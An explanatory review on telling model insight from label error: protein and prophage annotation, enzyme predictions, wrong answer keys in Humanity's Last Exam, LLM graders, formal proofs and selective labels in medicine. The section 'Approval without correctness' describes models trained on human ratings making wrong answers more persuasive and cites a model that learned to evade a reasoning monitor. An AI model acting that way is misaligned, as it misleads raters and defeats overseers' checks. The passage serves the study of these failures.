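Some researchers look for missing annotations inside a model instead of in its predictions. Protein language models learn to fill in hidden amino acids in a sequence, without annotations. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small one, ESM-2, which represents each amino acid as a list of 320 numbers at each stage of processing. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of 10,240. Each pattern is called a feature, and researchers can see which amino acids activate it.

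They compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators have reviewed. Up to 2,548 features in a single layer matched an annotation well, compared with at most 46 of the model's neurons.

One feature was active on just two amino acids in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It was active in all 45 such regions in the test set and nowhere else, but its recall was 0.011 because the annotation covers the whole region. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1.

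They then looked at cases in which a feature was active but Swiss-Prot had no label, and described three.

- One feature marks the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. Every protein that activated it strongly had the label except one. InterPro, another database, lists the pattern for that protein.
- Another feature marks a region called peptidase S1, found in enzymes that cut up other proteins. InterPro again lists the region for a protein that has no such label in Swiss-Prot.
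- A third feature is active next to the places where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Most of the proteins that activate it have no binding sites on record. Simon and Zou suggest where the sites might be, but say that this needs further work to validate.

The first two cases show that a missing annotation in Swiss-Prot can be a gap in the database rather than a model error. InterPro already had the information, so these cases are not new biology. InterPro relies largely on software that recognises known sequence patterns, so the confirmation is a match with another prediction method, not a laboratory result. Simon and Zou didn't count how many of all the unlabelled activations were correct, and three chosen examples can't show how often a feature that contradicts the database is right.

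Later work has the same difficulty. *RumiFold* (2026) compared features with annotations on 100,000 proteins, and notes that its scores are lower bounds because a missing annotation counts as a negative. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features, and GPT-5 agents described each one in words. Every feature therefore has a label, but the labels are a language model's interpretations and need checking too.

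### Viral DNA in bacterial genomes

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced a large genome language model, trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA instead of on proteins. Its developers found a feature in the model that was active on prophages, which are stretches of DNA that viruses have inserted into bacterial genomes. The feature was also active in some regions that contained genes typical of prophages but that a standard detection program had not marked as viral.

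The feature responds to more than viral DNA, though. Bacteria store short pieces of DNA from past viral infections between repeated sequences, and the feature was active on these pieces. It stayed active when the developers replaced the pieces with scrambled DNA, so it must partly respond to the arrangement around them. An unexpected activation is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that a virus left the DNA there.

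*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only on prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal numbers and about 0.79 for the best traditional program.

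They also did the kind of count that Simon and Zou didn't. They took the 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but that were not on the list of verified prophages, and searched each one by hand for genes that viruses need to build their shells and tails, insert their DNA or burst the host cell.

| Result of the review | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely prophage | 22 (7%) |
| Possible prophage | 92 (30%) |
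| Weak signs of a virus | 113 (37%) |
| Other DNA that moves between genomes | 47 (15%) |
| Unlikely to be a prophage | 31 (10%) |

So the list was incomplete and the models' scores were slightly too low, but most of the unlisted regions were probably not intact prophages. Agreement between models helped only a little in identifying real ones. Fewer than half of the regions that at least ten models had flagged were likely prophages, presumably because different models mistake the same mobile DNA for viruses. The researchers may also have rejected some real but unfamiliar viruses, because they could recognise only genes that resemble known ones.

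### The enzyme functions that were not new

Developers can use the open-world assumption to excuse any false positive as a discovery that nobody has confirmed yet. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues tested this possibility on a set of published predictions for the bacterium *E. coli*. About a quarter of its proteins have no precise known function, even though it is one of the best-studied organisms. DeepECTransformer's developers had used their network to give full EC numbers to 453 of these proteins, and had confirmed three of the predictions in the laboratory.

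De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues examined each of the 453 predictions, using five databases and a tool that searches for papers on similar proteins.

| Result | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already had the function | 136 (30%) |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 (6%) |
| Correct and new to UniProt | 3 (0.7%) |
| Uncertain | 42 (9%) |
| Contradicted by existing evidence | 245 (54%) |

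The precision of these predictions was therefore between 37% and 46%, depending on how many of the uncertain ones are right. But most of the correct ones were not new. In 121 cases, UniProt had exactly the same EC number, and 87% of those numbers were already in the version of the database that the developers used to train the network. Published papers had already reported the functions of the three that were new to UniProt, but curators had not yet recorded them.

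Of the 290 predictions that UniProt didn't already contain in the same or a more precise form, 3 were right, 42 were uncertain and 245 (84%) were wrong. Proteins that are still unknown after decades of research are the hard cases, so it isn't surprising that a model is much less precise on them than on a typical test set.

Several kinds of evidence exposed the errors. In some cases, another protein was already known to do the predicted job. The network predicted that YrhB was the enzyme for one step in making a certain compound, but *E. coli* has a known enzyme for that step, QueD. Bacteria without QueD can't carry out the step, though they should be able to if YrhB did the same job. In other cases, the organism doesn't do the predicted job at all. The network predicted that YjhQ makes mycothiol, but *E. coli* doesn't produce mycothiol and lacks the genes for the other steps in making it.

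Another 126 errors stood out because the network gave the same EC number to many unrelated proteins. For example, it labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of enzyme that helps bacteria respond to their surroundings. None of the 12 resembles a histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that 8 of them do something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think the network defaulted to labels that were frequent in its training data when it lacked useful information about a protein.

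Most of these checks require knowledge of the whole organism, which a model given one sequence at a time doesn't have. Some could be automated. *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations* proposes tests of whether all the annotations of a genome make biological sense together, to complement contests such as CAFA that score each protein separately.

### When a laboratory test isn't enough

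De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues do not accept all three of the predictions that the developers had confirmed in the laboratory. They accept the one for a protein called YgfF but consider the one for YjdM uncertain. YjdM broke down a phosphorus compound in a test tube, but earlier work suggested that *E. coli* lacks this activity. In most other bacteria, the gene also isn't near the genes for processing such compounds, where one would expect to find it if it helped with that task.

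They reject the third. The network had predicted that YciO does the same job as its relative TsaC, which carries out the first step in chemically modifying certain RNA molecules. In a test tube, YciO did produce the right compound, but at 0.14 nanomoles per litre per minute, 20,000 times slower than TsaC's 2,800 under similar conditions. In living cells, YciO doesn't do TsaC's job. It also has a large positively charged patch that TsaC lacks, and its gene is often next to one involved in processing a different kind of RNA. YciO may have inherited a trace of activity from an ancestor it shares with TsaC.

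The developers' experiment correctly showed that YciO can carry out the reaction. But the annotation was supposed to record what the protein does in the cell, and establishing that also required evidence from living bacteria. The EC number doesn't distinguish the two, because it describes a reaction and not its role in an organism. *Predicting Functional Diversity Within Enzyme Families* notes that EC and Gene Ontology labels are also often too coarse to identify an enzyme's exact function in the process it belongs to.

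De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also looked for signs of error in the network itself, using a method that estimates how much each amino acid contributed to a prediction. For correct predictions, a few amino acids contributed a lot, and these were often ones known to take part in the reaction. For wrong predictions, no part of the sequence stood out. These results are averages over groups of proteins, so they don't show how reliably the method would identify a single wrong prediction, but they could help curators decide which predictions to check first.

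## Language models: wrong answer keys, human graders and checked proofs

Developers often test language models on exam questions and score the answers against an answer key. The key consists of human judgements, much like a curator's protein annotations, but it tends to look more reliable because each question seems to have one right answer. As models improved, errors in the key made up a growing share of the models' apparent mistakes.

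### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name (HLE), with 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists in many fields. Reviewers had about five minutes per question, which is often too little to confirm an answer that took a specialist hours to work out.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human review and AI analysis. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading when judged against published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

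The organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it, which probably made the problem worse. A model that gives the right answer counts as failing whenever the key is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models give the right answer to 80%. Of the 950 questions with correct keys, only 190 pass the filter. Nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys pass too, because the models rarely give the same wrong answer as the key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% before any human reviewer sees the questions.

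Later checks found lower error rates than FutureHouse did, but still high ones. In the organisers' audit, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure was 25% when one expert's disagreement was enough to count, so the counting rule may explain part of the difference from FutureHouse. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible answer.

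Some other questions had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue depended on a maximum number of loading cycles that it didn't give. The answer key assumed 10 million, but engineers also commonly use 1 million, so a model that used 1 million would be marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

### A corrected version

The most extensive re-check is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists judged each problem, answer and explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. If a question seemed faulty but repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a third group chose the final version. The researchers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, often because deciding would have required knowledge they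 didn't have.

Many revisions affected only the explanation, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of four models answered correctly before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only questions whose problem or answer had changed.

| | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
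|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. Unchanged questions should contribute almost nothing to the gain, so the problem or answer must have changed in roughly a quarter of the questions.

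The corrections didn't change the order of the models on the full test, but they narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7 points to 5. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, because it had been marked wrong for more correct answers under the original key than its rivals had.

The corrected scores could be slightly too high. If the models' answers influenced a repair, the repair would raise their scores whether or not it was right. People would also be less likely to suspect a wrong key if most models agreed with it. Experts made the final decisions, which limits both problems but doesn't remove them.

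One correction concerns speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes each word and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects it. The target accepts a word with probability min(1, P_target / P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities the two models give the word. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was below 1, because hardware introduces small numerical differences between the two calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory. The old answer still describes what an engineer might observe in practice, so the fault may have lain as much in the question as in the key.

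HLE-Diamond is a refined version of HLE with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models independently, replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its main index in October 2026. The firm also revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors in AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual knowledge.

### How a 5% error rate reorders the best models

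Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. Models A and B never give the key's wrong answer, while Model C gives it on 35 of the 50.

| | Right where the key is right (950) | Right where the key is wrong (50) | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 950 | 50 | 95.0% | 100% |
| Model A | 940 | 50 | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| Model B | 930 | 45 | 93.0% | 97.5% |
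| Model C | 920 | 15 | 95.5% | 93.5% |

Model C is the least accurate but scores highest, above even the perfect model. A model could behave like this because the answer key leaked into its training data, or because it learned the same misconception as the person who wrote the question.

Scoring against the key also understates how much better A is than B. A makes 10 real mistakes and B makes 25, but they are scored as making 60 and 70. A therefore appears to make about 14% fewer errors than B, when it actually makes 60% fewer.

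These effects matter much less when scores are lower. If one model truly answered 30% of the questions correctly and another 45%, 50 wrong answer keys could not reverse their order. Near the maximum score, a few wrong keys can decide which model comes first. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its main index in September 2026 because models had saturated it, meaning that their scores were too close to the maximum to be useful.

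Keeping the questions secret helps prevent answer keys from leaking. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or withheld answers. Secrecy doesn't address shared misconceptions, and it makes wrong keys harder to find because outsiders like FutureHouse can't inspect the answers.

### Validating a model grader

A simple answer key doesn't work well for essays, medical advice or long calculations, so developers often have another language model grade the answers. Some graders, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* calls equality checkers, only check whether a final answer means the same as the key. Others apply a list of written criteria or choose the better of two replies.

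To validate a model grader, developers usually have people grade a sample of the same answers. If the model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, developers treat it as an adequate substitute. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, for example, physicians judged whether AI responses met particular criteria, and their agreement with each other ranged from 55% to 75%. The model grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians to about the same extent.

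How much agreement a good grader should reach depends on how divided the experts are. In their chest X-ray study, Elangovan and colleagues calculate it for an expert who follows the majority as often as the rest of the panel does:

expected score = Σ (number of items at each level of agreement × that level) / total number of items

If experts agree 95% of the time on 70 items and 60% of the time on 30, an expert's expected score is (70 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.60) / 100 = 84.5%. An expert would have about 2 chances in 100,000 of scoring 80% or more on 100 items with 60% agreement, but a 99% chance on 100 items with 90% agreement. A low score on disputed items is therefore weak evidence that a grader is bad.

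A respectable score on items that people disagree about is also weak evidence that the model is good. Elangovan and colleagues used Claude 3 Sonnet to label sentence pairs. On pairs where fewer than 80% of people chose the majority label, the chance-corrected agreement between people was 0.04, while the model's agreement with the human majority was 0.39. The model did worse than people on the unanimous pairs. The comparison on disputed pairs favours the model because it matches the model's majority label against the human majority label, and a majority label contains less noise than one person's answer.

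The same study shows why agreement metrics can mislead when one judge is a model. The researchers ran the model 20 times on each pair, and its chance-corrected agreement with itself was 0.97. People's errors partly differ from one occasion to the next, which lowers their agreement and helps researchers notice that something is wrong. A model can make the same mistake in all 20 runs, so researchers can't count on low agreement to reveal its errors.

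### When the grader is the better judge

Suppose a HealthBench criterion concerns a matter of fact, such as whether a recommended dose is safe. By the agreement formula, even a perfect grader would agree with a physician only as often as the physician is right. A grader with higher agreement must repeat some of the physician's mistakes, and developers who adjust a grader's instructions to raise its agreement could easily teach it to do that.

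But many of the criteria are not purely factual. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, had three language models sort the criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, where normative criteria involve a judgement about what a good response should do. By majority vote, the models classed about 70% as normative, though individually Claude put 91% in that class and Gemini 71%. A grader can predict the physicians' shared view on a normative criterion better than an individual physician does, but it's hard to see how the grader could show that all the physicians were wrong.

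### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all the judgements were "met", two people giving random answers at that rate would agree 65% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

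The researchers split the variation in the judgements into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Some physicians are stricter than others | 2.4% |
| Some criteria are harder to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The first row shows that strict and lenient physicians are not the main source of disagreement. When the researchers left out the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

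The 81.8% in the last row includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in quality that they agreed about, because the statistical model had no term for the individual response. Based on the overall rates of disagreement and of "met" judgements, about 60 of the 82 points come from physicians judging the same response differently, and about 20 from some responses being better than others.

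Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for what predicts disagreement, mostly without success. The physicians' specialty had no detectable effect, although they had to guess it from the cases each physician graded. Disagreement was slightly more common when the wording was more normative. A classifier given a numerical summary of the whole text did no better than chance at identifying disputed cases.

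The clearest result was that physicians disagreed more when the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously. This multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, so if physicians disagreed on 20% of clear cases, they would disagree on about 39% of unclear ones. Questions with complete information but no settled medical answer barely changed the odds, which were 1.01 times as high. Perhaps physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled agree that a good response should admit it, but each fills in missing facts about a patient differently.

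Test designers can therefore remove some disagreement by writing fuller cases, but probably not much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation still has no known cause.

### Graders that follow the key

Developers can avoid relying on preferences by testing graders on problems with a verifiable answer. Yeadon and colleagues did this with 237 solutions that three models wrote for 79 of the HLE physics questions. After they corrected the answer keys, physicists and two AI models looked for the first false step in each solution. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

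| | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Right answer, no error in the reasoning | 130 |
| Wrong answer | 83 |
| Right answer, but an error in the reasoning | 24 |

Eight models, one of which had also written a third of the solutions, then judged whether each solution contained an error. When they weren't given the correct answer, their balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity, with chance at 0.50) averaged 0.64. When they were given it, the average rose to 0.80, which looks like a large improvement in checking.

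But nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong answer, where the grader could notice that the two answers differed. For the 24 solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, having the answer did not clearly help.

The researchers tested this by giving seven of the graders false answers and telling them the answers were known to be correct. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the share of faulty solutions that the graders flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to 39 points below the share they flagged with no answer. When the false answer contradicted a correct solution, the share of correct solutions they flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of these new false alarms, the graders placed the supposed error in the reasoning, where there was none.

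A grader like this mostly measures agreement with the key, even when it is told to check the argument. If the key is wrong, the grader may mark down a better answer and give a plausible reason for doing so. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats (2026)* found a similar effect in 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. Model graders given a deliberately false solution sometimes awarded almost no marks to correct answers.

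The usual validation, rank correlation with human markers, could have missed much of the damage from a false solution. Gemini 3 Pro's correlation was 0.85 when it was given no solution and still 0.74 when it was given a false one. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the answers, so a grader can unfairly take marks from most students and still correlate fairly well with human markers.

### Approval without correctness

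Human graders can also reward wrong answers. Developers train many language models on people's ratings, making highly rated responses more likely. If raters can't always detect wrong answers, a model can improve its ratings by becoming more accurate or by making its wrong answers more convincing. The table shows an invented case in which the wrong answers become more convincing but accuracy doesn't improve.

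| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Correct answers that raters approve | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 40% | 70% |
| All answers that raters approve | 70% | 82% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 77% | 66% |

The model presents all its answers as correct, so the approval rate is also the rate at which raters agree with it. Persuasion alone has raised agreement by 12 points and made approval a less reliable sign that an answer is right.

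Something similar can happen when the judge is a model. Yeadon and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and others, in which a model trained against a monitor that read its reasoning learned to reason in ways that evaded the monitor. Because the model was trained to get the monitor's approval, that approval was no longer an independent check.

Preference results are therefore hard to interpret when the responses come from a model trained on preferences. Borgohain and Mariathas mention a study in which physicians preferred a language model's answers to clinicians' answers on most of the qualities they rated. The model's answers may have been medically better, or just longer, clearer and more confident. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need cases where they know the right answer and the raters don't. They can then measure how often raters approve wrong answers before and after the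 model is trained on preferences. Researchers can check computer programs with tests the raters never saw, but they may have to wait for an outcome to check medical advice.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a proof can establish a result without an answer key or anyone's approval. People or AI models can write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language using a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved.

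For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user defines an even number as twice some whole number. If a = 2j and b = 2k, then a + b = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which is twice a whole number. A textbook might leave out the step from 2j + 2k to 2(j + k), but the kernel requires a justification for it, which is the rule for taking out a common factor. If any step lacks a valid justification, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it looks.

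Formal proof checking is much stricter than human review. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, two physicists agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one. Of the 154 solutions with correct final answers, 24 had a mistake in the reasoning. A proof checker would reject a formal proof containing any of those mistakes.

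The checker also makes the reliability of a proof's author irrelevant. A model may produce a thousand bad proofs before a good one, and the kernel will reject the bad ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) point to AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also found that leading models sometimes fail simple tasks like counting coffee mugs in a picture.

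Some results are so easy to check that they hardly need a proof assistant. In July 2026 Terence Tao discussed one such result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, found with the AI model Fable. A polynomial map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, and its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map reverses the first. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) reverses it.

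One map with such a determinant refutes the conjecture if it sends two different points to the same place, since no map can then reverse it. Anyone can calculate the determinant and evaluate the map at the two points. Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. The result of the calculation doesn't depend on whether experts had believed the conjecture.

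The exponent of matrix multiplication is a clearer case of experts expecting the wrong answer. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ operations, an exponent of 3. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers thought the best possible value was 2. Andreas Maier reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best method, compared with 8 for the school method and 4 if the exponent had been 2. A test with 2 as its answer key would have marked the correct answer wrong.

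### What people still have to check

A proof checker guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that its kernel has no relevant bug, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who writes "a − b = 0" for two natural numbers, intending to say that they are equal, has written that a is no larger than b. Lean would accept a valid proof of that statement, and the user could believe they had proved the two numbers equal.

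An impossible condition can cause a similar problem. Any claim about "every even prime number greater than 2" is true, because there are no such numbers. If a long formal statement accidentally contains a contradiction like this, a model may find an easy proof of a theorem that applies to nothing. People also need to check whether the proof adds axioms, because an extra axiom could assume what the proof was supposed to establish.

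For the matrix result, people have to compare the formal definition of the exponent with the usual one. The faster method is the easier half to confirm, and outside researchers have since proved it again. The other half concerns every possible algorithm, so nobody can confirm it by running examples. Readers have to check which operations the formal definition of an algorithm allows and how it counts them. If the definition left out legitimate methods, a faster algorithm could still exist even though the theorem was valid.

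## How to sort disagreements into insight, error and ambiguity

A proof checker can settle a disagreement only when somebody can state the question in a formal language. For a disputed scan or blood cell, researchers need other ways to find out whether the model has detected something real, made a mistake, or given one of two defensible answers. The five methods below work best together because each can miss problems that another would catch.

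### Asking experts to look again

Most researchers start with adjudication, in which experts take a second, more careful look at the cases where the model and the original label differ. Gitau, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling*, did this with images of white blood cells from a public contest. The labels sort the cells into 13 types, several of which are easy to confuse because they are neighbouring stages in the development of the same cell. Blood specialists at a Norwegian hospital reviewed every training and validation image on which a model disagreed with the label, along with a sample of training images on which the two agreed.

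| Reviewers' verdict | Disputed images (1,789) | Agreed images (1,954) |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, label wrong | 975 (54.5%) | |
| Label right, model wrong | 624 (34.9%) | |
| Both right | | 1,673 (85.6%) |
| Both wrong | | 156 (8.0%) |
| Ambiguous | 190 (10.6%) | 125 (6.4%) |

The model's answer was right more often than the label in these disagreements, but this depended on the types of cell involved. When one was "lymphocyte" and the other was "variant lymphocyte" or "blast" (an immature cell), "lymphocyte" was often wrong, whether it was the label or the model's answer.

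An invented example shows why the sample of agreed cases matters. A model and a doctor each judge 1,000 cases and differ on 100. Reviewers find that the model was right in 55 of these, the doctor was right in 30, and the other 15 are ambiguous, which we count as wrong for both. If all 900 agreed answers are correct, the model was right in 955 cases and the doctor in 930. But if both were wrong in 4% of the agreed cases, each made another 36 errors that reviewers would miss by checking only the disagreements.

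| | Model's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming all agreed answers are right | 95.5% | 93.0% |
| Counting the 36 joint errors | 91.9% | 89.4% |

The model's lead is 2.5 points whether or not joint errors are counted, because a joint error lowers both accuracies equally. Reviewing only the disputes is enough to compare the model with people, but it makes both look more accurate than they are. The model's error rate is 4.5% if only disputes are reviewed and 8.1% once joint errors are included, and a hospital would want to know the higher figure before using the model on its own. Reviewers can estimate the joint error rate from a random sample of the 900 agreed cases. If they check 200 and find 8 joint errors, the true rate among agreed cases is probably between 2% and 8%, which puts the model's accuracy between about 89% and 94%.

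In the blood cell data, joint errors probably outnumber the label errors found through disputes. The model agreed with the label on roughly 31,500 training images. If 8% of those labels are wrong, about 2,500 are errors, compared with 803 found through disputes in the same set. This estimate is rough because the researchers sampled by cell type, and some types had much higher error rates than others. For plasma cells, the reviewers rejected 25.5% of the agreed labels.

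The model had also been trained on most of the labels it was checking, so it may have repeated some of their mistakes. Disputes revealed label errors in about 3.1% of the validation images but only 2.4% of the training images. Researchers can avoid this problem by splitting the data into parts and checking each part with a model trained on the others.

Reviewers who know which answer came from the model may favour one side, either deferring to the software or defending a colleague. Gitau and colleagues do not report hiding this information. Such bias would matter most in the ambiguous cases. In the invented example, the model's lead would have been 4 points if the reviewers had decided all 15 ambiguous cases in its favour, and 1 point if they had decided them all in the doctor's.

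A blinded review shows both answers in random order without naming their source. It also includes agreed cases, each with a plausible wrong alternative, so that reviewers can't assume every case is a dispute. If reviewers read a scan from scratch, they may miss the same faint shadow that the first reader missed, but showing them the model's mark may lead them to see a shadow that isn't there. One solution is to put decoy marks on some healthy scans and count how often reviewers report a finding there.

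Blinding the reviewers doesn't help if they miss the same things as the person who made the label. In the earlier example, radiologists had wrongly learned from their textbooks that a faint sign was harmless. A panel of their colleagues would have unanimously and confidently overruled the model on all 98 of its correct alarms. Adjudication can confirm an insight only if people recognise the evidence when they look again. When reviewers record a "model error", it may mean only that none of them can see what the model is responding to.

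*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that nobody can detect biased labels from routine records alone, because a difference between two groups could come from the labels or from a real difference in illness. It suggests comparing the labels with other health outcomes or running a dedicated experiment.

### Finding out what happened

An outcome such as a biopsy result or a later diagnosis doesn't depend on what reviewers can see in the image. But outcomes often exist only for cases that somebody chose to test, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

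D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved an application that the model would have refused, the company's records showed whether the borrower repaid, but when the officer refused an application that the model would have approved, there was no loan to repay.

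In medicine, the missing outcomes are usually the ones that could reveal an insight. If a radiologist flags a scan that the model clears, the patient has a biopsy, which shows who was right. If only the model flags the scan and nobody acts on it, the patient goes home without a biopsy. An evaluation based only on biopsies would give the radiologist a sensitivity of 100%, because the radiologist would have flagged every known cancer.

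A model trained on such data has the same gap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the model learns P(Y | X, D = 1) instead of P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome, X is the recorded information and D = 1 means that a person's decision allowed the outcome to be seen. The model learns how often patients like this one are ill if a doctor was worried enough to test them.

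Statisticians can often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are scarce in it. This requires every kind of case to have some chance of being in the sample, and patients whom doctors never test have none. The records must also contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. A doctor may test someone because they look pale or describe their pain in a worrying way, and the records may include neither detail. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors gives misleading evaluations.

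In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) get around part of this with contraction, a method that uses differences between decision-makers. For instance, some judges release many more defendants on bail than others. The same idea would work in a breast clinic that assigns women to radiologists at random. Suppose that for every 1,000 women, one radiologist orders 80 biopsies and finds 30 cancers, while a stricter colleague orders 50 and finds 22. Researchers can have the model rank the first radiologist's 80 women by risk and keep only the top 50. If those 50 include 28 of the cancers, the model and the first radiologist together have found 6 more cancers than the stricter colleague with the same number of biopsies.

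All 80 women had a biopsy, so nobody has to guess an outcome. But the model chooses only among women whom a radiologist already suspected. Contraction can show that a model ranks suspicious cases better than people do. It can't show that the model has found a sign that every radiologist misses, because a woman with only that sign would never be among the 80.

For cases without outcomes, researchers can at least calculate the best and worst possibilities. D’Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares the total cost of errors by people and by a model. When there is one group of human decision-makers, the gap between the most and least favourable result for the model is:

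width = (1 + ℓ) × share of cases that only the model would have approved

Here ℓ is the cost of refusing a reliable borrower, relative to the cost of lending to someone who defaults. If these costs are equal, and the applicants whom the officers refused but the model would approve make up 5% of all applicants, the width is 2 × 5 = 10 percentage points. The model gains 5 points if all those applicants would have repaid and loses 5 if all would have defaulted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise reports only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker has information that the records lack.

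A randomised trial with two groups of decision-makers can narrow the range. Suppose a model would approve 700 of every 1,000 applicants. Cautious officers approve 550 of those 700, and 540 repay. Generous officers approve 620 of them, of whom 500 repay and 120 default. The generous officers' results alone leave the outcomes of 80 applicants unknown. But random assignment makes the two groups of applicants alike, so at least 540 of the 700 would repay and at least 120 would default. That accounts for 660 and leaves 40 unknown.

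De-Arteaga and colleagues fill the gap differently. Where experts nearly always make the same decision, they treat that decision as the true label. They applied this to calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether a child went to live outside the home within two years, which the researchers knew only for investigated calls. Their method helps a model learn what experienced staff already know, but it would be a bad way to look for insights because it assumes that experts are right wherever they all agree. If a model found a risk they had all overlooked, it would count as an error under the added labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues recognise that consistency can come from shared misconceptions and leave that case for later work.

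To learn whether alarms that only the model raised are right, a hospital can offer tests to a random sample of the flagged patients. This gives an unbiased answer even if doctors know things that aren't in the records. If testing is too risky or expensive, the hospital can instead search later records for diagnoses among untested patients, as the studies of pancreatic scans and mammograms did. That takes years, and some patients move away, die of something else or have an illness that nobody ever diagnoses.

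### Does the model add anything to the human judgement?

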